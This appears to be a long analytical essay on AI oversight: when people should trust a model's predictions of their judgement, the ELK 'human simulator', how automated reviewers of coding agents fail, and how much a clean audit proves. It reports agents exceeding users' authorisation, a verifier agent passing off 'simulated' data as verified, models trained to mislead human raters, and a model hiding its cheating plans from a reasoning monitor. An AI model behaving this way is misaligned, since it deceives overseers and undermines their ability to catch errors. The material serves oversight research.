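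By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets because he thought they tied the question to an over-simple theory of decisions. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) uses a weather forecaster instead. At 6 p.m. the forecaster gives rain a 50% chance, and overnight he updates this by a fixed procedure. Suppose a colleague finds that whatever data arrive, the procedure will bring the chance below 20% by 8 a.m. The evening forecast is then defective, and a conscientious forecaster would revise his methods. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. He uses this to derive the equation above for people who have exact probabilities and know what they are.

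### Foreseen drugs and forgotten dinners

The difficulty with Reflection is that people can foresee their judgement getting worse. In an example David Christensen published in 1991, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% sure now.

William Talbott's example from the same year involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that in the distant future you will have forgotten this meal and will remember only that you have spaghetti at about 10% of dinners. Reflection requires you to be 10% sure now that you are eating spaghetti, even though it is on the plate in front of you.

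Van Fraassen defends the principle without amending it. He says it covers only opinions that are the person's own, which excludes words spoken under hypnosis or torture and the silence of the dead. For changes that a person can resist, he appeals to integrity. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. He says she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency makes that impossible, her later opinions aren't really hers. He thinks a person who has forgotten their past meals should have a definite opinion about how often they ate something, but not about whether they ate it on any particular day.

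These replies protect the principle by restricting which later opinions count, so the difficulty becomes deciding which ones do. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it gives an overseer little help. Van Fraassen himself mentions someone who, after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy, confidently announces that he can drive home. A model that predicts what people say would predict that announcement, so its designers have to decide whether it counts as his judgement.

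Van Fraassen allows that a person's later thinking may be careless or mistaken. Expecting such faults conflicts with Reflection only if they lead "in a predictable and foreseen direction away from truth". This is very close to premise 1 of the argument for adopting predictions.

### Briggs's repair

Briggs limits the principle to people who are certain that, between now and the later judgement, everything they come to accept as evidence will be true and they will conditionalise on it. Conditionalising means adopting the probability they already gave the claim on the supposition of that evidence. This restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, follows from the ordinary rules of probability with a few idealising assumptions. Someone about to take LSQ fails the first requirement if the drug makes them hallucinate evidence, and the second if it distorts their reasoning. The diner fails the second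 because forgetting isn't conditionalising.

Hardly anyone is certain of either thing, so Briggs adds a version for people with doubts:

Pr₀(A | Pr₁(A) = r) = r − D

where D is how much too high the person expects the later probability to be, compared with what true evidence and proper updating would support. This is the same kind of correction as the earlier one of adding d, the expected error, to a prediction.

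Briggs applies it to a case from Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he says "heads", you will be 100% sure of heads. Supposing this happens, you should now be only 95% sure of heads, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly. D is therefore 5 points.

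In a second version, Persi talks faster when he is guessing. His slow reports are always right and his fast ones are right half the time, but you will believe both. D is still 5 points on average, but it is 50 points for the fast reports and zero for the slow ones. Anyone who paid attention to his speed could do much better than you.

D can also be close to zero when the person's later judgement is unreliable. Suppose the manager always ends up 70% sure after talking to a certain sales representative. In half of these cases the evidence supports 50%, in the other half it supports 90%, and she can't tell which case she is in. Her expected errors cancel, so she should adopt the 70%. Briggs calls this kind of agreement with Reflection a lucky coincidence, which comes from the person not knowing how they will go wrong rather than from confidence in their later judgement. An overseer who adopts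 a model's predictions only because she can't anticipate its errors may be in the same position.

The remaining argument concerns bets. Suppose someone who is about to take LSQ gives herself a 0.1% chance of being able to fly. A bookmaker gives her 10 cents for a ticket that pays €100 if she can fly, then sells it back to her for €99 once the drug has convinced her that she can. She loses €98.90, but her mistake is overpaying tomorrow, and believing today that she can fly would not make her wiser. Briggs says that such bets reveal self-doubt, a suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, and that this suspicion is often entirely reasonable.

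A later paper, *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that a person who violates Reflection need not face a guaranteed loss if we don't assume that people are infallible in certain ways. Spohn (2023) keeps Reflection, van Fraassen's forward-looking principle, and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

### Which later self the model predicts

Designers of a predictor can check whether the judgement it predicts meets Briggs's two requirements. "What the manager would decide" could mean her decision after ten minutes, after a week with the file, or after a week with an AI assistant, and these decisions can deserve very different amounts of trust.

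The method works better when she would spend the time mostly thinking harder about information the model already has than when she would gather new information. Suppose three of 100 changed bank accounts belong to fraudsters, and her considered judgement would involve phoning each supplier, which always settles the matter. A predictor without access to the calls can do no better than give each account a 97% chance of being genuine, and a system that acts on those forecasts will pay all three fraudsters.

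The overseer may also forget relevant information, because in Christiano's counterfactual loop she may review a case long after the system has acted. If the manager reviews an invoice six months later and has forgotten a colleague's warning that nobody recorded, she is in the same position as Talbott's diner. She would have more time to judge but less information, and an accurate predictor would predict the judgement she would make without the warning.

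Whether someone should defer to her later self also depends on who or what would influence her in the meantime. Briggs imagines a student who expects a philosophy department to turn her into a theist. The student should defer if she thinks the department would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it would make her worse at judging evidence. The same applies to a manager whose predicted self has spent a week with an AI assistant. If the assistant shows her true and relevant facts and she weighs them properly, she should adopt the predicted conclusion even if she can't yet see the reasons for it. If the assistant is like Persi, she should discount that conclusion.

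*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that judges its plans by predicting how happy people will later be with the results. Manipulating those people into being pleased may be much easier than serving them well. The paper proposes having people in one possible future evaluate a different one by asking an AI what happens there, so that making the inhabitants of the evaluated future easier to please would not improve its score. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this basic idea can probably work, though the judges may have different preferences from the people whose future they judge.

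Judgement can also go wrong without a manipulator. In one thought experiment, air of a slightly unfamiliar composition slowly drives people mad, so gradually that an outside observer notices nothing wrong. If most compositions had this effect, taking the most common conclusion across many imagined deliberations would favour the one reached by people who had gone mad. The suggested safeguard is to keep the people who deliberate, as far as possible, in the conditions to which humans are adapted.

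### The human simulator

Someone may tamper with what the overseer sees, even if nobody tampers with the overseer herself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imaginary vault in which an AI protects a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences may be too complicated for people to follow, and the video would look just as good if a fake had replaced the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the swap somewhere.

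The natural remedy is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, but only for cases simple enough that they can be confident. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the model's representation of events into human terms, and so gives the answer a person should believe. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

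| What happens | Human conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief openly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Still there | Gone | Still there |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the data gives no advantage to the truthful reporter, the direct translator. Labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,990. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this advantage, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative, or training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. But even with perfect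 labels, the two reporters would match the data equally well.

The human simulator reports M, which equals J. It passes the first test of trust perfectly but fails the second wherever people are fooled. A counterfactual loop is designed to build this kind of simulator, which makes the choice of J even more important.

Choosing a better-informed J helps, but Christiano and colleagues found no version that always works. In one version, the people giving the answers also operate the vault and try to fool other people, so they know about tricks that an observer would miss. A reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of, and it would then miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

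Next, they let people use AI assistants to learn the missing science. But training a model to make good predictions may take much less work than producing explanations that people can follow, so the vault's AI might still use facts its overseers had not learned. Finally, they imagine people adopting whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. That picture might contain no such thing as a diamond, and then people could not use it to answer the question.

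These counterexamples show that the failures are possible, but not how often they would happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. They thought it plausible that the simplest training would produce a truthful reporter in practice, since translating what the model has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer.

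### Later attempts to get at what a model knows

One proposal from a competition for new ideas was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would be 80% sure that the diamond is there, the reporter answers "yes" in about 80% of such cases, using details unrelated to the diamond to choose which ones. Its answers then vary with the state but still reflect only what a person would believe.

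Cywiński and Ryd (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word from the model's internal activity, both by converting intermediate stages of its calculation into words and by breaking the activity into separate features. This shows that researchers can find information in a model's internals that its answers leave out. The test was much easier than the vault, though, because the researchers had chosen the secret and could check whether they had found it.

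*Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* studies a case closer to oversight, in which models called monitors read the record of another AI's work and judge whether it cheated on its task. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turned the monitors' internal activity into text. On some sets of records, this text revealed cheating that the monitor's stated verdict had missed. Reading the reasoning that the monitor wrote before its verdict worked even better.

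## How accurately models predict people's judgements

The model has to predict whichever judgement the designers choose as the target J. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how well simple formulas predict such judgements, and software companies now publish error rates for models that approve an agent's actions in place of the user.

Psychologists use a method called judgmental bootstrapping. A researcher collects an expert's past judgements, finds the formula that best reproduces them, and then uses the formula instead of the expert. The researcher doesn't need the correct answers, so the method works even when they arrive late or never. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates each caller's risk but only occasionally learns what happened to them.

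### A formula for each psychologist

Goldberg tested the method on the records of 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis against which judgements could be checked. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on these scores that best reproduced their ratings. The weighted sum of a patient's scores then predicted that psychologist's rating.

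On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the predictions of their own model. Goldberg also compared the ratings and the predictions with the diagnoses:

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
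| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

In 25 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons. But the gain was small, and the task was hard. Even the best possible weights for these 11 scores reached only 0.46.

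### Why a model can be more accurate than the person it predicts

A psychologist who sees the same profile twice may rate it differently because of boredom, tiredness or distraction. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula always gives the same profile the same rating.

Suppose the finance manager estimates the fair price of repairs. Her estimates are €30 too high on average, because she trusts familiar suppliers too much, and they vary from day to day with a standard deviation of €40. Her mean squared error is 30² + 40² = 2,500. A model that learned only from her estimates, and exactly predicted her average estimate for each repair, would have a mean squared error of 30² = 900. Its prediction M would still be €30 too high, but it would be closer on average to the truth X than her own judgement J.

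A real formula also loses some of what the expert knows, such as that two scores mean more together than separately. Goldberg uses an equation that shows both effects:

accuracy of the judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G·Rₑ

- **Rₑ** is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth (0.46 in Goldberg's data).
- **Rₛ** is how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge (0.77).
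- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas (0.68).
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain (0.08).

The typical model therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and knowledge the formula doesn't capture adds about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs from the measured 0.28 because these figures are averages over 29 people. On this task, the psychologists lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from anything a linear formula couldn't capture.

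A model of a judge reproduces the errors that the judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight.

Modelling people's judgements also stops improving accuracy once something else has removed the inconsistency in them. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancelled most of their individual variation, and the model of that average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. Christiano's proposals try to predict the conclusion of a committee or of one person after long thought. If that conclusion is already consistent, replacing it with a prediction may save time but probably won't make it more accurate.

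### How much of the expert's skill the model captures

The success of bootstrapping might suggest that the formula extracts an expert's wisdom and leaves out the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing models of judges with formulas whose weights he and a colleague, Corrigan, had chosen at random. They decided only whether each piece of information should count for or against. They also tried giving every piece of information the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth:

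| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
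| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of judges were more accurate than the judges in every task. But random weights did at least as well as the models in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better than the models in all five. Dawes concludes that experts know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but are bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did.

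If a model of a manager's judgement is more accurate than she is, it has not necessarily learned how she weighs evidence. Any consistent formula that uses the right information might do as well, and one fitted to the correct answers might do better. Such a formula can be fitted for fraudulent invoices, because the fraud eventually comes to light, but not for a charity's budget if the right division is whatever the people responsible would conclude after careful thought.

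Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of experts were less accurate than the experts themselves. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of them classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios because their distributions were very lopsided, and found that 72% of the models were then more accurate than the officers. The way a researcher prepares a model's inputs can therefore affect how easy the experts seem to replace. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

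### Results from many tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of those people had an estimated average of 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from statistics in the original papers, and they acknowledge that only tests on new cases can establish how accurate the models are. The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks, so its figures may differ slightly.

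The average correlation between people's judgements and models of those judgements was 0.80. It was no higher for tasks with predictable answers than for tasks with unpredictable ones. In field studies, however, unlike in laboratory experiments, people were more consistent when the answers were more predictable.

Models had the largest advantage when the truth was easy to predict from the available information and the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. The advantage was smaller when judges had to find or interpret the information themselves. In tasks with more than three pieces of information, judges who did this had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the information ready-made. A formula also predicted their judgements less accurately (0.75 compared with 0.83). Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges relied on information that the researchers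 had left out of the models.

The finance manager's phone call to a supplier is information of this kind. A study that gave her and the model the same list of facts would not measure what she gains from the call, so it would probably overstate how well the model could replace her.

A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), again found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges. The advantage was larger in studies that measured accuracy against an objective outcome than in those that used a subjective standard or a test score.

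### Agreement with oneself

A model cannot match a person's individual decisions perfectly if the person would not make the same decisions twice. Goldberg reports that in the previous ten years of research, simple linear formulas had predicted the judgements of many kinds of judges about as well as could be expected given the judges' own reliability. A model that agrees with a person as often as the person agrees with themselves can still be improved.

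Suppose the manager has a usual answer for each invoice, which she would give on most days, and departs from it at random 5% of the time. If she decides the same invoices twice, her two decisions match when she gives her usual answer both times or departs from it both times:

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

A model that always predicted her usual answer would match a single set of her decisions 95% of the time. It would agree with her more often than she agrees with herself. A model that only reached 90.5% would be getting her usual answer wrong on 5% of invoices, because

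0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

Her lapses are random, but the model might fail on the same kind of invoice every time and still have the same agreement score as her.

Goldberg's psychologists rated 861 profiles each, and the people in Karelaia and Hogarth's studies made an average of 88 judgements. These experiments measure how well formulas predict judgements that people make in a long series. An overseer who wants predictions of her considered judgement has to supply examples of it, or a reason to think her quicker answers are a good substitute. If a considered judgement takes five hours, judging a tenth of Goldberg's patients, or 86 cases, would take 430 hours. A more complicated model might need far more examples than a formula with 11 weights.

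### Models that approve actions in the user's place

Automated reviewers for coding agents apply security rules and also have to infer what the user has authorised. Their developers have published how often those inferences are wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. Some actions, such as reading files, skip both stages. A fast filter checks every other action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

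Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company:

| | False alarms | Misses, real actions | Misses, artificial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

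Adding the second stage prevented about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about 9, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved, according to Trębacz and colleagues. On artificial tests, it missed 9.7% of cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It missed 0.7% of cases in which text planted by an attacker led the agent to run hostile code or send out data, and 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. Since the two companies used different tests, their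 figures don't show which reviewer is better.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with people, in the experiment where 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The published counts are enough to work out how often the testers and the reviewer made the same decision:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

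Auto mode's decisions correctly predicted what the testers would click for 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%), but they were right about whether the command was dangerous 89% of the time.

How carefully people answer depends partly on the question. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. A model trained on the answers to those action requests would learn to predict approval almost every time.

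Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and used another model to grade the harm in each one. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own settings, so some of the difference may come from the users or their work rather than the reviewer.

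### Which cases the errors fall on

Two reviewers can have nearly the same agreement score but make very different errors. Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer with Anthropic's rates of 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses would wrongly block about 40 safe actions and let through 8 or 9 dangerous ones. A reviewer that approved everything would let through all 50 dangerous actions, but both reviewers would be right about 99.5% of the time.

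Remus and Jenicke made a similar complaint about the research on bootstrapping, arguing that correlations ignore how much more harmful some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions are about choosing the best from a group, such as which applicants to admit, and that correlation is a suitable measure of how well a method ranks them. He added that the critics had not specified any differences in harm that would change his results. His reply is a good one for a university with a fixed number of places, but it doesn't help an overseer who must decide whether to allow each action separately, when a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a miss could destroy a database.

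Miss and false-alarm rates are more informative, but they are averages too. Anthropic examined the 17% of cases the reviewer missed and found that in most of them, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

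The developer knows of a group of cases in which the reviewer tends to overestimate what the user has authorised. A user who also knows this has a reason to check any drastic action that follows a vague request. Condition (c), under which she should adopt the predictions unchanged, does not hold for her in those cases, even if she finds no fault with the predictions in other cases.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's agent on 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the limits often were not. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions that followed. The paper stresses that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because it used deliberately difficult tasks and Anthropic used ordinary work. Some of the unsafe actions were of a kind that auto mode permits without review. It allowed 70% of those it did review.

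Ji and colleagues used another AI model to label the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. This is a score of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All six disagreements involved edits to files. Either the edit had no clear target, or the person and the model disagreed about whether editing a file directly, instead of using the proper command, made a permitted change unsafe. Ji and colleagues say these disagreements don't affect their main findings, which concern actions on things the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The same 88% agreement would be much more worrying in a study of whether agents use the proper commands.

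People and models may also miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of the ones it allowed. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The number of refusals is small, but the difference suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

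A model can also make mistakes that people find easy to spot. Goldberg devised a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, and Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better than it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula but abandoned it because it made obvious errors. The formula's average accuracy does not show whether the hospital was right, because that depends on how much harm the obvious errors did compared with the less obvious ones that clinicians made in its place.

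## What it shows when an overseer finds no errors

The Ann Arbor hospital rejected its formula because of visible mistakes. An overseer may instead adopt a predictor's predictions because she looked for mistakes and found none. How much this should reassure her depends on her detection power, the chance that she recognises a wrong prediction when she examines one.

### The weight of a clean audit

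Suppose the finance manager thinks the payment predictor is either faultless or wrong in 5% of cases, and considers the two equally likely. She checks 200 randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors. To keep the calculation simple, assume she never mistakes a correct prediction for a wrong one.

A faultless predictor is then certain to pass, while a faulty one passes only if she misses every error it makes. Write r for its error rate, d for her detection power and n for the number of cases. Each case has a chance rd of exposing an error, so a faulty predictor passes with probability (1 − rd)ⁿ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

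Pr(faultless | no errors found) = 1 / (1 + (1 − rd)ⁿ)

The result depends heavily on d. The third row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught a dangerous command:

| Detection power | Chance that a faulty predictor passes | Probability that the predictor is faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 13.6% | 26% | 80% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |

In every row, the manager could truthfully report checking 200 predictions and finding no errors. A faulty predictor would make about 10 errors in 200 cases. With a detection power of 50%, she should expect to catch five of them, so catching none would be very surprising. Catching none is the normal result if her power is 2%, because she should then expect to catch only 0.2. At that power, she would have to audit about 5,000 cases to learn as much as someone with a power of 50% learns from 200.

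The overseer may not know her own detection power. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 50% or 2%. A faulty predictor would have a 0.6% chance of passing the audit in the first case and an 82% chance in the second. She has to average these two chances, which makes the predictor 71% likely to be faultless. If she averaged the detection powers instead, she would get 26% and wrongly conclude that the predictor is 93% likely to be faultless. The clean result is also evidence about her detection power. If the predictor is in fact faulty, the clean result makes it 99% likely that her detection power is 2%.

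This poses a difficulty for the argument for adopting predictions. Its first premise, that the overseer cannot anticipate the predictor's errors, is easiest to satisfy when she is bad at recognising errors, but that is also when it is the weakest evidence of accuracy. The manager who could not tell two groups of disputed invoices apart was in this position.

### Unexploitable and accurate

People who can't find an error in the price of a heavily traded share are right to treat that as strong evidence that there is none. Yudkowsky explains why in a book about when outsiders can hope to outdo established institutions. Anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it, and their trades push the price towards the right value. This attracts thousands of skilled people, who need no permission to act and soon learn whether they were right. An investor who sees no error can therefore rely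 on all those people's ability to find one as well as their own. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a $20 bill, which is probably fake or glued down if it has lain for hours on the floor of New York's Grand Central Station, because so many people have walked past it, but is worth picking up on a deserted street.

His contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, at an enormous cost to the country. He could not profit from this belief because Japanese share prices already reflected investors' expectation that the policy would continue. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy improved. The policy persisted even though several well-known economists had pointed out the same mistake.

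Yudkowsky cites the 2.3% growth of Japan's economy just after the Bank of Japan changed its policy as evidence that he was right. A reader replied that the earlier record was not so bad, since output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. Even if Yudkowsky was wrong about Japan, there are still two different reasons outsiders may be unable to exploit an estimate. It may be accurate, or those who can see the error may gain nothing by acting on it and have no power to correct it.

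A payment predictor's errors eventually show up as fraud or unpaid suppliers, but a model that predicts how a charity's trustees would divide its budget after long thought may never be tested. If the trustees never get the time to think, critics can object to the division but can't point to any outcome that proves the prediction wrong. We should then expect ten years without a proven error whether the predictor is excellent or terrible, so that record is not evidence either way.

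Christiano's random consultations would partly solve this problem. If the trustees deliberate about a few budgets, the charity can compare the predicted judgement M with their actual judgement J. This comparison would not show whether J is right.

### How often people catch a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people supervise a coding agent. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks despite a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

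The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome and recognised another 4 that they failed to fix, so they detected about 45%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with the 71 silent defects:

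| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without this kind of targeted checking. In five cases, someone had the evidence on the screen and did not realise it showed an error.

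The participants' confidence would not have revealed the defects they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness also helped, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating.

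The share of defects that participants fixed also varied greatly, from 75% in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest. If the payment predictor's errors were as hard to spot as the defects in the hardest task, a clean audit of 200 cases would make it only 69% likely to be faultless. At the average detection rate of 45%, the same audit would make it 99% likely.

A predictor that rarely makes visible mistakes may also make its overseer less attentive. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is consistent with Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate fell during a session. If the effect is real, each month without a visible error makes the next month's clean record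 weaker evidence.

The tasks were short, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because the work felt unimportant. A manager responsible for real money might check more carefully, though she would also have far more cases to review.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

An overseer with too many cases to check may hand the checking to another model. That model's power to detect this particular predictor's errors then matters in the same way as the overseer's.

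*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Other verifiers worked from the same inputs as the agent they were checking and reached the same wrong decision.

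Some agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one.

These figures do not measure how often the verifiers catch errors, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any run in which a verifier caught an error and rescued the task. The annotator was a language model, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check its work. It placed the start of the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs where they could compare the two.

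Human supervisors may have trouble catching a false belief that enters an agent's work early. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who mostly reviewed an agent's work after it had finished and did little monitoring while it ran. By the time they reviewed the work, a false belief may have shaped all of it.

Adding more monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of a predictor's errors. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of the errors get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses are errors that none of them can detect, at least 5% get past all three, or at least 50 times as many. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) therefore argues that a rule for approving payments should depend on which monitors an attacker can fool together, not just on how many must agree.

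### When training removes only the visible errors

Acting on an audit can lower the detection power of the next one. Suppose the predictor is wrong in 5% of cases, and the manager always recognises half of these errors and never recognises the other half, so her detection power is 50%. She reports every error she finds, and the developers train the predictor until it stops making errors of that kind. Its error rate falls to 2.5%, but her detection power falls to zero. Her next audit will find nothing, however many cases she examines. If she still believes that her power is 50%, she will conclude that the predictor is almost certainly faultless.

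Training can also reward errors that people fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks, and that wrong answers became harder to recognise. A person who approved more answers after such training might have thought that the model had improved.

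Developers have seen a similar effect when monitoring a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an unreleased model's reasoning often included plans to cheat on coding tasks, which a second model could read. When OpenAI penalised the model for such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating.

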